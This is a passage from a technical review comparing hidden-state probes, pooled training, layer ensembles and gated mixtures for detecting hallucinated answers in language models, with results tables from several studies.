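In the same experiments, the mean difference alone averaged 0.834 and regularized logistic regression averaged 0.952. The mean difference would have been the best possible probe with unit noise, but when noise differs by direction, the best linear probe is Fisher's discriminant, which gives less weight to noisy directions, as *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) explains. The noise in real hidden states is very uneven. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates that its data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

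The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than its height, which depends on the assumed noise. The ceiling of 0.76 is therefore not a forecast. It would be 0.92 if the noise along the shared direction had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.

**Overlapping specific shifts.** Smaller groups of real tasks also share directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes an experiment that erased from the hidden states whatever predicted one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. Each new probe still worked on its own type and some of the remaining types, but failed on the rest. So some directions were useful for several types but not all. This overlap makes transfer between some pairs of tasks better than the model predicts.

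Specific shifts can also oppose each other, which the model's right-angle assumption rules out. Under that assumption, a borrowed probe's AUROC never falls below 0.5, because its separation a²/√(a² + b²) cannot be negative. However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports an AUROC near 0 for negated statements in early layers. Piratla and colleagues studied a version of the model that allows AUROCs below 0.5. Its tasks share a specific direction whose strength varies from −1 to 2, relative to a common shift of strength 1. With unit noise, a probe trained at strength 2 has an AUROC of 0.26 on a task at strength −1, so it ranks most pairs backwards.

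Averaging many such tasks does not fully solve the problem, because the average strength is 0.5, not zero. The averaged probe keeps some of the specific direction and scores 0.74 on the task with strength −1, where a probe along the common direction alone would score 0.92. To address this, Piratla and colleagues compare the tasks, identify the directions along which they disagree, and keep only what is common and at right angles to those directions. This cannot work in the simple model, because every new task has a new specific direction that comparing the old tasks cannot reveal. Whether such methods can beat plain pooling on hidden states depends on how often tasks reuse the same specific directions.

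The specific part may even depend on who wrote the answers. In a small pilot with 817 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Lee and colleagues computed the mean difference on ready-made answers and applied it to answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave an AUROC of 0.477. The formula described above may therefore not fit as well when the mistakes are the model's own.

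**Shifted task averages.** The model doesn't specify where each task sits in hidden-state space. A task's position doesn't affect AUROC within that task, but it can make a fixed threshold much less accurate. For example, a probe along the shared direction with d = 1 and a threshold halfway between the average scores of right and wrong answers has an accuracy of 69%. If the answers of a new task all score 2 units higher, the AUROC stays at 0.76 but the accuracy falls to 53%, because the probe now classifies nearly every answer as right.

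Shifted averages also affect training. If tasks differ both in their averages and in how often the model answers correctly, a mean difference computed over the whole pool partly separates easy tasks from hard ones. The derivation avoids this by taking the difference within each task before adding the differences together. The shifts are useful for a gate, though, because there would be little basis for distinguishing tasks if they all had the same average hidden state.

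## One probe trained on many tasks

Liu and colleagues ran the first large test of pooling, and their results are also the most favourable. They trained a single probe on 41 datasets, and it worked moderately well on eight others from tasks absent from training. Azizian and colleagues later pooled six datasets at a time, tested on a seventh, and concluded that pooling does not solve the transfer problem, although the two studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions.

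### A pool of 41 datasets

Liu and colleagues gathered 49 datasets and grouped them into 17 tasks. They used 14 tasks for training, including judging whether a film review is positive, working out what a pronoun refers to, reading comprehension, multiple-choice science questions and simple arithmetic. They used the other three only for testing: answering short factual questions without a source text (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ), summarizing news (XSum and CNN/Daily Mail), and choosing a sensible continuation for a sentence or story (Story Cloze, HellaSwag and CoPA).

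The language model read a prepared text containing a question and an answer it had not written, and the probe predicted from the model's internal state at the last token whether the answer was right. "Hallucination" here therefore means a supplied answer that is wrong or a supplied summary that contradicts its article.

Where a dataset came with answer options, the team picked a wrong option at random. For most free-form answers, they asked GPT-4 to invent a false but convincing one. One example in their instructions to GPT-4 asks for the missing word in the title of Wolf Mankowitz's novel "A Kid For Two...". The right answer is "Farthings" and the false one is "Kookaburras". For one set of texts written from data tables, they changed some table entries but not the text, so that the two no longer matched.

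The probe also took an unusual input, the combined outputs of selected attention heads. Heads are the parallel units that make up the attention component of each layer. LLaMA2-7b-chat, the main model in the study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. The team trained a preliminary probe on every head, using the pooled training data, and measured each probe's accuracy on validation examples from each training dataset. For each dataset, they kept only the one or few heads whose probes were most accurate. They joined the outputs of all the chosen heads into one long vector and trained the final probe on it.

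With one head per dataset, this vector has at most 41 × 128 = 5,248 numbers. Keeping one or two heads per dataset worked best, and keeping more lowered accuracy slightly. Probes on heads were at least 3 percentage points more accurate than probes on ordinary hidden states.

### Accuracy on unseen tasks

Liu and colleagues first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, as several earlier studies had done. The logistic regression probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of the answers in the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The mass-mean probe's accuracy fell from 77% to 51%. Both probes did worse on the eight datasets than asking the model directly whether each answer was correct, which gave 63% accuracy.

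The pooled probes did much better. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets for LLaMA2-7b-chat under three conditions. In the strictest, the training data contained nothing from the test task. The second condition added the other datasets from that task, and the third added examples from the test dataset itself.

| Method | Test task absent from training | Only the test dataset absent | Test dataset included |
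|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% | 62.6% | 67.5% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| Pooled mass-mean probe | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Pooled logistic regression | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |

The first two methods involve no training, but they use a threshold or a few worked examples in the prompt. The columns show where these mostly came from. Fine-tuning adjusts all the language model's parameters so that the model itself answers "correct" or "wrong".

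The first column is a fair test of an unseen task by the strict definition. The team chose the heads and all other settings using only the training tasks, and the boundary between "right" and "wrong" also came from the training data. However, the training data included versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences. This overlap did not inflate the result, since the averages on the other six datasets (72% for the mass-mean probe and 70% for logistic regression) are slightly higher than on all eight.

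Adding other datasets from the test task made little difference, raising logistic regression by 2 points and lowering the mass-mean probe by 1. Adding the test dataset itself raised logistic regression by another 8 points. More than half of that gain came from the two sets of summaries, where accuracy rose from 66% to 90% on XSum and from 85% to 96% on CNN/Daily Mail. Much of what the probe lacked on unseen tasks was thus specific to single datasets, and some of it may have little to do with truth.

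The correct summaries came with the datasets, but GPT-4 wrote the false ones, so a classifier could learn to recognize GPT-4's style. Fine-tuning reached 96% and 99% accuracy on the summaries when the training data included examples from the same dataset, which is suspiciously high for a 7-billion-parameter model checking facts. Adding CNN/Daily Mail to the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy on XSum from 79% to 58%.

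But GPT-4's style cannot explain the whole result on unseen tasks. SciQ and the three sentence-completion datasets contain no text from GPT-4, because their wrong answers come from the datasets' own options. On these four, the mass-mean probe still averages 72% and logistic regression 69%, compared with 65% for asking the model.

The results for two other models were less uniform. With Mistral-7b, the mass-mean probe reached 77% on the unseen tasks, 18 points more than asking the model. With LLaMA2-13b-chat, it reached 74%, only one point more than asking the model. This version of Mistral is a base model that was not trained to follow instructions, which probably explains why it judged answers so badly when asked. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shared direction becomes more pronounced in more advanced models. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, and for the largest of them the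 probe was barely better than asking the model.

### More tasks or more examples

Liu and colleagues found that the variety of training tasks matters more than the number of examples. Accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose as they went from one training task to fourteen, while training on about 410 labelled examples, ten per dataset, worked roughly as well as training on almost 33,000.

The method needs more than ten labelled examples per dataset, because those ten are only used to fit the probe's weights. The team also used 100 validation examples from each dataset to choose the heads, and further labelled data from the training tasks to choose the remaining settings. Someone with only ten labelled answers per dataset could fit the final probe but would have trouble finding the right heads for it.

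### Leaving out one dataset of seven

Azizian and colleagues ran the leave-one-task-out test on answers the models had written themselves. On every left-out dataset, the pooled linear probe had a substantially lower AUROC than a task-specific probe. This is a little surprising for trivia, because probes trained on just one of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA had worked on the other two.

In the same study, probes trained this way and used with the default threshold accepted 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, on average over the held-out datasets. Their balanced accuracy was therefore (52% + 66%)/2 = 59%. The share of wrong answers accepted varied greatly between datasets. Its 80th percentile was 69%, so on some datasets the probes accepted most of the wrong answers.

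When the training data included all seven datasets, however, a single pooled probe performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes.

Azizian and colleagues compared this pooled probe with a cruder one, made by training seven separate probes and adding their weight vectors. The two performed about equally well, which shows that the separate probes do not interfere with one another when added. The researchers take this as confirmation that the tasks' directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere. But directions that point partly the same way would reinforce one another, so the result is also compatible with partly shared directions.

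A further experiment checked whether pooling had merely given the six training tasks the wrong weights. The researchers took the six weight vectors θ₁ to θ₆ and looked for the best combination

θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆

using labelled answers from the seventh task to choose the α's. The best combination still did worse than a task-specific probe, even though it had access to labels that a leave-one-task-out test forbids. So something in the seventh task's direction is missing from the other six, and reweighting them cannot supply it. Azizian and colleagues call this direct evidence that the directions are orthogonal. That goes too far, because the simple model predicts the same shortfall for tasks that do share a direction, provided each also has a specific one.

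### Reading 70% as success or failure

Liu and colleagues compared their probes mainly with guessing and with asking the model, and 70% is a success by that standard. The same score would look like a failure next to the baseline Azizian and colleagues used, which was probes trained on the test task. In Liu and colleagues' study, pooled logistic regression lost 10 points when the test task was absent from training, and on XSum it fell from 90% to 64%. The gap may be larger still when measured against probes trained on each test dataset alone, which the team did not train. Conversely, the 59% that Azizian and colleagues reported is better than chance.

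The two studies also used different measures, but this explains little of the disagreement. In the simple model, an accuracy of 69% with a well-placed threshold corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, which most people would call mediocre. A badly placed threshold lowers accuracy without changing AUROC, so it may explain part of the low 59%, though the drops in AUROC show that the ranking got worse as well.

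Even after allowing for differences in baseline and metric, the first study's pooled probe still looks better on new tasks, at about 70% against 59% for the second study. One likely reason is that its training data was larger and more varied. It was trained on 14 tasks, while a probe in the second study was trained on six datasets, two or three of them trivia.

Another possible reason is the source of the answers, which could make detection harder or easier. If a model's training data never mentioned Mankowitz's novel, the model cannot distinguish "Farthings" from "Kookaburras" as the correct answer, so a probe on supplied answers fails wherever the model lacks the knowledge. This may be why even fine-tuning on Natural Questions reached only 70% on that dataset. When the model has to write its own answer without the knowledge, the answer will usually be wrong, and a probe can succeed by detecting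 the model's uncertainty.

However, a model's own mistakes are often answers to which it assigns high probability, and these may be harder to detect from its hidden states than random wrong options. In a small pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction computed on ready-made answers performed at chance on the model's own answers, which suggests that this difference affects detection.

No experiment has yet combined the strengths of both studies by using dozens of varied tasks and answers that the model wrote itself. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 11-point difference comes from the task pool and how much from the answers.

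### Newer pools of question-answering data

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller leave-one-out test on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MMLU (exam questions) and HaluEval (a benchmark for hallucination detection). The basic detector is a small neural network that takes the hidden state of the last token as input, in the style of Azaria and Mitchell.

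Their own method, LaaB, adds a second detector during training. The language model first answers the question, then generates a "Yes" or "No" verdict on whether its answer was right. The first detector uses the hidden states of the answer to estimate whether the answer is right, and the second uses the hidden states of the verdict to estimate whether the verdict is right. A "Yes" verdict is right exactly when the answer is right, and a "No" verdict is right exactly when the answer is wrong. Training penalizes the detectors for violating this rule as well as for their ordinary mistakes. After training, the user keeps only the first detector, so detection doesn't require asking the model for a verdict.

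The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The second column refers to SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers (here 15) and checks whether they agree.

| Test dataset | Asking the model | Comparing sampled answers | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other three | Trained on the other three with LaaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
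| Natural Questions | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The basic detector lost only 0.03 on held-out TriviaQA, but the training pool still contained the very similar Natural Questions. The pool had no dataset that similar to MMLU, and on held-out MMLU the detector lost 0.14 and did slightly worse than asking the model. Pooling therefore failed on the only one of these datasets that comes close to being an unseen task.

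LaaB improved all four held-out scores of the basic detector. Mi and colleagues also applied it to two other detectors, one based on output probabilities and one on attention patterns, and it improved ten of the twelve held-out scores in total. They attribute the gains to the rule discouraging detectors from relying on cues peculiar to one dataset, since such cues seldom fit both the answer and the verdict, but the experiment does not test this directly. On MMLU, LaaB brought the basic detector only to about the level of comparing sampled answers, which needs no training but requires generating 15 extra answers per question. The comparison slightly favours sampling, because the team tuned the sampling method's threshold on validation data from the test dataset. Some of the losses may also come from a badly placed threshold, which affects macro F1.

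A change of input may help more than a change of training. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, replaced the hidden state with a much shorter description of how uncertain the model is at each layer. They used the "logit lens", a technique that applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had to choose its next token there. The result is a probability p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. Its entropy,

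H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

is low when one token dominates and high when many compete. At every layer, TriLens records the entropy for the output of the attention component, the output of the feed-forward component, and the hidden state. A model with L layers thus gives 3L numbers, which is 84 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 3,584 in a single hidden state.

The researchers trained a small neural network on these numbers for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD2, HotpotQA and TriviaQA). Separate networks for each dataset had an average AUROC of 0.91. One shared network trained on all four datasets averaged 0.895, about 0.014 lower. In a second test, they trained on one dataset and tested on another. The average AUROC was 0.848 for a network on the entropies and 0.678 for one on hidden states, and none of the entropy results fell below 0.79.

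The entropies may have transferred better because an entropy has the same meaning whatever the candidate tokens are, while the direction that separates right from wrong answers in a hidden state can differ between tasks. This would also fit the finding of Orgad and colleagues that a plain logit often matches a transferred probe, since both results suggest that the signal shared between tasks is largely the model's uncertainty.

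Yang and colleagues rightly warn against reading their results as universal generalization. All four datasets are question answering, and the shared network was trained on all of them. The labels for HaluEval and SQuAD2 came with the datasets, so at least part of the test seems to use ready-made answers. The researchers did not train the network on several datasets and test it on one left out, and they did not include mathematics, code or summaries. On Qwen2.5-7B, the network's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the network that used hidden states. This suggests that a model's uncertainty is not always the best signal, even on these datasets.

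### Asking a question before reading the hidden state

Pooling requires labelled data from many tasks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, tried to make hidden states more alike across topics without collecting such data. Their method, PRISM, puts the text into a question such as "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" and takes the hidden state at the end of the question. The model is about to answer at that point, so the hidden state should contain more information about whether the statement is true and less about its subject.

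They tested this on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences about six topics, using LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The average cosine similarity between the mass-mean directions of two topics was 0.46 without a prompt and 0.79 with a similar prompt ("Is the above statement correct?"). The prompt also raised the accuracy of detectors trained on one topic and tested on the others, from 56% to 75% for the mass-mean probe and from 66% to 77% for a small neural network.

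The model itself answered such a question correctly, with "Yes" or "No", for only 62% of the sentences. The detectors thus extracted more information from the hidden state than the model's answer reflected, although some of the difference may arise because the model answers "Yes" too readily, a bias that a trained detector can correct for.

Trained on a single topic, these detectors came within several points of the 83% that Azaria and Mitchell reached by pooling five topics, though the 83% came from the best of five layers. Zhang and colleagues did not try the prompt with pooled training data, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up or are the same gain.

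The team chose the prompt using labels from all six topics, including the test topics. This probably had little effect on the results, because the mass-mean probe scored between 69% and 77% with each of the ten prompts the team compared, far above the 56% it scored without a prompt. The chosen prompt ranked third.

Other kinds of test statements were harder. When the neural network was trained on plain statements, its accuracy on negated ones rose from 49% without the prompt to 73% with it. Its accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "or" rose only from 50% to 53%. All of these tests use short factual sentences, so they show transfer between topics and sentence forms within one task.

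One experiment used the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions. The researchers trained on the first fifth of the questions and tested on the rest, which cover largely different categories of misconception. The prompt raised the AUROC of the mass-mean probe from 0.53 to 0.71 and that of the neural network from 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.64 for SelfCheckGPT. The labels came from applying a cut-off to a text-similarity score, and Santilli and colleagues found that such labels often disagree with human judgement. The prompt also helped with two lower cut-offs, so the improvement does not depend on one particular cut-off. No experiment trained a probe on one task, such as trivia, and tested it on another, such as arithmetic, so the method's value for unseen tasks remains unknown.

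### Fine-tuning the whole model

Researchers have also trained the entire language model to judge answers, which is a far more flexible method than a linear probe. According to the review by Azizian and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, fine-tuned models on a varied mixture of tasks and found that performance fell on held-out data but remained decent. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, report good results on a couple of unseen datasets but did not test transfer systematically. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b-chat on the same pool as their probes, so the two methods can be compared directly. With one training task, fine-tuning did worse than the probes on unseen tasks, but with all fourteen it reached 78%, against 70% for the better probe. This was still more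 than 7 points lower than when the fine-tuned model had seen the test dataset.

Fine-tuning also made the original probes more accurate. When the team applied them without retraining to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, accuracy on the unseen tasks rose from 69% to 75% for logistic regression and from 70% to 74% for the mass-mean probe. Learning to judge answers had apparently moved the hidden states of right and wrong answers further apart along directions the probes already used. To get this benefit, a user has to run every answer through a second, fine-tuned copy of the model, which gives up the computational savings that made probes attractive.

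## Several probes combined into one detector

A pooled probe uses a single weight vector for every task, while a detector made of several probes can use different probes for different layers of the language model or different kinds of answers. Such detectors usually outperform a single probe on the kind of data they were trained on, though often by very little. Far fewer results are available for new tasks. In the most direct test of a gated mixture on unseen tasks, Azizian and colleagues found that it did no better than a pooled linear probe.

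### Votes and attention across layers

CH-Wang and colleagues combined layers by giving each layer's probe a learned weight that was the same for every response. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) compared several simpler rules with a more elaborate one. They trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer. One rule took a majority vote over all these probes. The other rules each used a single probe: the one for the last layer, the one most accurate on validation data from the training dataset, or the one most confident about the given answer.

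CLAP reads all the layers together. It compresses each layer's hidden state to 128 numbers with a learned projection, then feeds them as a sequence, one position per layer, to a small transformer. A learned vector at the start of the sequence collects information from the layers through attention, and a linear classifier turns the result into a probability. The attention weights depend on the input, so CLAP can rely mostly on layer 12 for one answer and on layer 25 for another, whereas a vote counts every layer equally. For Llama-7B, CLAP has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe.

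This flexibility helped only a little on the datasets that supplied the training examples. The main comparison used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. CLAP's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer, depending on the model. For the two trivia datasets, the labels depended on whether an answer's word overlap with the reference answer passed a cut-off, a method that Santilli and colleagues found unreliable.

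The transfer test used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The Wikidata sets cover the country a city is in, a player's date of birth and the cast of a film. Training on each dataset and testing on each of the other four gives twenty pairs. The table shows the percentage by which CLAP's AUROC exceeded each rule's, averaged over the twenty pairs. These percentages are relative, so a 5% gain over an AUROC of 0.60 would be 0.03.

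| Model | Over the last layer | Over the most accurate layer | Over the most confident layer | Over the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.9% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1% | 1.3% | −1.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 2.4% | −1.6% | −2.2% | 5.9% |

CLAP always beat the majority vote, but the vote was a weak baseline. On two of the five models, the vote did clearly worse than the single layer that had been most accurate in training, and on the other three it did about as well. Voting also discards each probe's confidence, which can lower AUROC. CLAP outperformed the most confident layer by an average of only 0.7% over the five models, and did worse on two of them.

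Relative gains also don't show how well any of these detectors worked. In a separate comparison on Llama 7B, CLAP scored 0.57 on the city questions after training on TriviaQA and 0.56 after training on Natural Questions. On new questions from the training datasets, it scored 0.82 and 0.87. Suresh and colleagues compared it with a probe of similar size that compresses the layers and joins them into one vector, without attention. They describe CLAP's advantage on the city questions as significant, but the differences were 0.006 and 0.014, both smaller than the variation between training runs. Cross-layer attention therefore made little difference in the only comparison that isolates it.

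The same transfer worked much better on Gemma 2B, where CLAP trained on TriviaQA scored 0.79 on the city questions. It scored slightly lower on TriviaQA itself, at 0.76, so Gemma's wrong answers about cities were probably easy to detect. Suresh and colleagues also rebuilt CH-Wang and colleagues' ensemble for this test. The ensemble and its best single member scored about the same on TriviaQA (0.77 and 0.78), but on the city questions the ensemble scored 0.66 and the single member 0.72. The weights that combined the layers had apparently overfitted to TriviaQA, although scores on the city questions varied by 4 or 5 points between runs.

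All twenty pairs use short factual questions, so CLAP passed only a test of transfer to new datasets from a familiar task, which is easier than transfer to a new task. The transfer experiments did not include StrategyQA, the only reasoning task in the paper.

### Averaging the best layers

LayerMix is a simple layer ensemble that Lee and colleagues propose in the same paper as their analysis of the mean difference. To score each layer, it runs five-fold cross-validation on the training answers with a regularized logistic regression and averages the AUROC over the folds. It then trains a new probe on each of the five best-scoring layers and averages the probes' probabilities. The five layers chosen for a given language model and training set are usually neighbours, such as layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B.

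The training and test data come from the same three datasets, TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies. The answers are ready-made, and the scores are averages over three models.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Probe on the middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Probe on the best layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
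| LayerMix | 0.954 |

The comparison with CLAP slightly favours LayerMix, because CLAP trained on two thirds of the data and LayerMix on four fifths, and because CLAP's designers built it for answers the model writes itself. Still, CLAP's lead of 0.01 over the last layer agrees with what its designers found, and a single probe on the middle layer beats CLAP without any search.

LayerMix's advantage over the best single layer is just 0.002, and a short calculation shows why it could hardly be larger. Suppose that K probes are equally good and that the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ between any two probes. The noise in their average then has the variance

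ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

If the probes' errors were independent (ρ = 0), averaging five of them would cut the variance to a fifth. With ρ = 0.97, the variance only falls to 0.976 of its original value. By the AUROC formula given earlier, that raises a score of 0.952 to 0.954. Neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vector, so a correlation that high is plausible. LayerMix is useful in practice because it finds good layers from the training data alone. Lee and colleagues tested LayerMix on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and it matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset.

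The high correlation suggests that averaging may not help on a new task. If the direction learned at layer 18 is wrong for that task, the directions at layers 17 and 19 probably are too. Lee and colleagues did not test LayerMix across datasets, but they did train a linear probe on the best layer of Mistral-7B using one dataset, then adapt it to another with 500 labelled answers from the new dataset. It scored between 0.64 and 0.75, compared with about 0.93 for a probe trained on the full new dataset. On an unseen task, those 500 labelled answers would not be available.

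### Twelve alternatives to a linear probe

Lee and colleagues also built twelve more elaborate detectors and compared them with a linear probe, a regularized logistic regression on a single layer. Eleven could be tested on the dataset they were trained on, where they scored between 0.68 and 0.89, compared with 0.952 for the linear probe. The weakest inputs were summaries of the hidden state. A detector that used only how the length of the hidden state changed from layer to layer scored 0.77, and one that projected the hidden state onto words in the model's vocabulary scored 0.68. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same hidden state changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 in each of nine settings.

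The paper concludes that complex detectors often fit noise instead of finding hidden structure. The neural network result supports this well for ready-made answers from one dataset. The twelve alternatives are weaker evidence, because at least one of them did suspiciously badly. It fitted a logistic regression to the joined hidden states from three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. It scored 0.87, while probes on those layers alone scored 0.91, 0.94 and 0.93. The joined vector contains all the same numbers, so the score should not drop that much. The fixed regularization may have suited the single-layer probe better than the alternatives.

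Three of the twelve were instead meant to transfer better between datasets. One trained a network to separate right from wrong answers while preventing it from recognizing which dataset an answer came from. Another expressed hidden states in terms of the vocabulary so that different datasets would look more alike, and a third rotated one dataset's hidden states to line up with another's. Their designers would expect them to lose some accuracy on familiar data in exchange, so a low score on that data is little evidence of whether they succeed.

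### A stack of ensembles

At the other extreme from LayerMix is the detector that Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, built for several languages. It computes summary statistics of the hidden states at a fixed number of layers, such as their length, spread and share of values near zero. A network with attention at several scales turns these, together with statistics of the next-token probabilities, into one vector per answer. Five types of classifier then judge this vector, including random forests, a support vector machine and logistic regression. A final logistic regression combines their verdicts:

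p(hallucination) = σ(β₀ + Σ βₘ log(pₘ / (1 − pₘ))),

where pₘ is the probability from classifier m.

Stacking classifiers this way can cause overfitting. A network usually does better on its own training examples than on new ones, so classifiers trained on its output for those examples would rely on it too heavily. Alvi and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training data into parts and, for each part, training a separate network on all the others. Every training example then gets its vector from a network that was not trained on it.

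The detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.986 on English question-answering data. This figure is hard to interpret because the right answers in the team's TriviaQA data are the dataset's own reference answers, while the wrong ones were written by Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing Gemma's wording or the length of its responses, without any information about truth. Lee and colleagues' experiments add to this suspicion, since detectors based on similar summary statistics did poorly there.

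Alvi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate the questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic, and they report that detection continued to work in all three. The questions and the kinds of error stayed the same, so the result does not show whether detection works on unseen tasks. Translation would also largely preserve a difference in length between reference answers and Gemma's responses.

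### Sixteen experts and one gate

Combining layers does not address the problem that a direction learned on trivia may be wrong for arithmetic. A mixture of probes does, at least for tasks in the training data. Azizian and colleagues tried a mixture of 16 experts, each a small neural network with two layers, and one gate. In a mixture of this kind, the prediction for an answer with hidden state h is

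p(right) = g₁(h)·p₁(h) + … + g₁₆(h)·p₁₆(h),

where pⱼ(h) is the output of expert j and gⱼ(h) is its weight. Training fits the gate and the experts together. Nobody tells the gate which task an answer belongs to, and an expert need not correspond to a task. Several experts could share the trivia questions, or one could handle both mathematics datasets.

The researchers trained the mixture on six of their seven datasets and tested it on the one left out. It performed about as well as a pooled linear probe and worse than a task-specific probe, even when they chose the mixture's settings by its performance on the left-out dataset. Choosing settings this way favours the mixture, so a poor choice of settings cannot explain the failure.

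Azizian and colleagues suggest a reason. They projected the hidden states of all seven datasets into two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. Most datasets formed separate clusters, with biology and mathematics clearly apart and the trivia datasets slightly mixed. Right and wrong answers differed little compared with the differences between tasks. t-SNE tends to exaggerate gaps between clusters, but if the separation is even roughly that strong, a gate can easily recognize the tasks it was trained on. An answer from a new task falls outside all the familiar clusters. The gate still has to produce weights for that answer, but training only tuned its weights for answers from the familiar clusters.

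The result agrees with the simple model's prediction that no gate can beat pooling on a task unrelated to the old ones. It is weaker evidence for the model's other prediction, that a gate should clearly help on familiar tasks. In the same study, one linear probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the task-specific probes, so there was little interference between tasks for a gate to remove. Pooling seems to reduce performance on familiar tasks less than it does in the simple model, which uses invented numbers.

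Six training tasks are also few for learning how to route a seventh. With dozens of varied tasks, a new task would more often resemble one in the training data, which is when a gate can help under the simple model. The experiment is therefore evidence against gates trained on a handful of tasks, but it did not test larger pools.

### Dividing answers by mechanism

If a gate fails because new tasks have no matching expert, one remedy is to divide answers by something that might recur in every task. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing them by where a probe's information comes from. In one of its examples, the model is asked for the capital of South Carolina and answers Columbia. The hidden state at "Columbia" can contain information that the model's attention components carried from the words "South Carolina" and "capital", as well as information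 that depends only on the answer's own text. The paper calls a truth signal of the first kind question-anchored and one of the second kind answer-anchored.

Luo and colleagues used attention knockout to find out which kind a probe relies on for a given answer. They ran the probe once as usual, then again with the attention from later tokens to the key words of the question set to zero in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If the probe's prediction switched between right and wrong, they labelled the answer question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. For example, an answer whose predicted probability of being right fell from 0.9 to 0.3 would be question-anchored, and one whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.25 would be answer-anchored.

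They did this for twelve models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets of factual questions: PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The probabilities shifted strongly for the question-anchored answers and hardly at all for the others. Blocking randomly chosen question words had almost no effect. The team then swapped the question's key words for those of another question, which should turn a right answer into a wrong one. The probe's prediction changed much more often for the question-anchored answers than for the others. Removing the question produced the same contrast.

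These tests are less independent than they look, because they all measure how the probe responds when the question is disturbed, and the labels already sort answers by that response. If an answer was labeled because the probe's prediction changed, and the probe was confident before the change, the shift must also be large. A measurement that does not use the labels gives better support for two mechanisms. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the team estimated how strongly the attention from question to answer affected the probe's error. The estimates formed two peaks, one near zero and one much higher, whereas a single mechanism of varying strength might have produced one broad peak.

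Luo and colleagues also found that the model's question-anchored answers were correct more often and concerned better-known people and things. They infer that the model uses the question-anchored pathway when it has the relevant knowledge and the other pathway when it does not. But the labelling method could produce part of this pattern by itself. Suppose hiding the question makes almost any answer look unsupported, which shifts the probe's prediction towards "wrong". The prediction would then change mainly for answers the probe had classified as right, so these would make up most of the "question-anchored" group. Since the probe is reasonably accurate, most of them would be right.

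The next step was to predict the label without any knockout. A classifier trained on the ordinary hidden states could tell the two groups apart reliably, which makes a gate possible. Luo and colleagues call this "self-awareness", though it only means that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the label. Their detector, Mixture-of-Probes, uses experts specialized in the different pathways. With one expert for each pathway, the law of total probability gives the natural way to combine them:

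p(wrong) = g·p_Q(wrong) + (1 − g)·p_A(wrong),

where g is the estimated probability that the answer is question-anchored, and p_Q and p_A are the predictions of the two experts.

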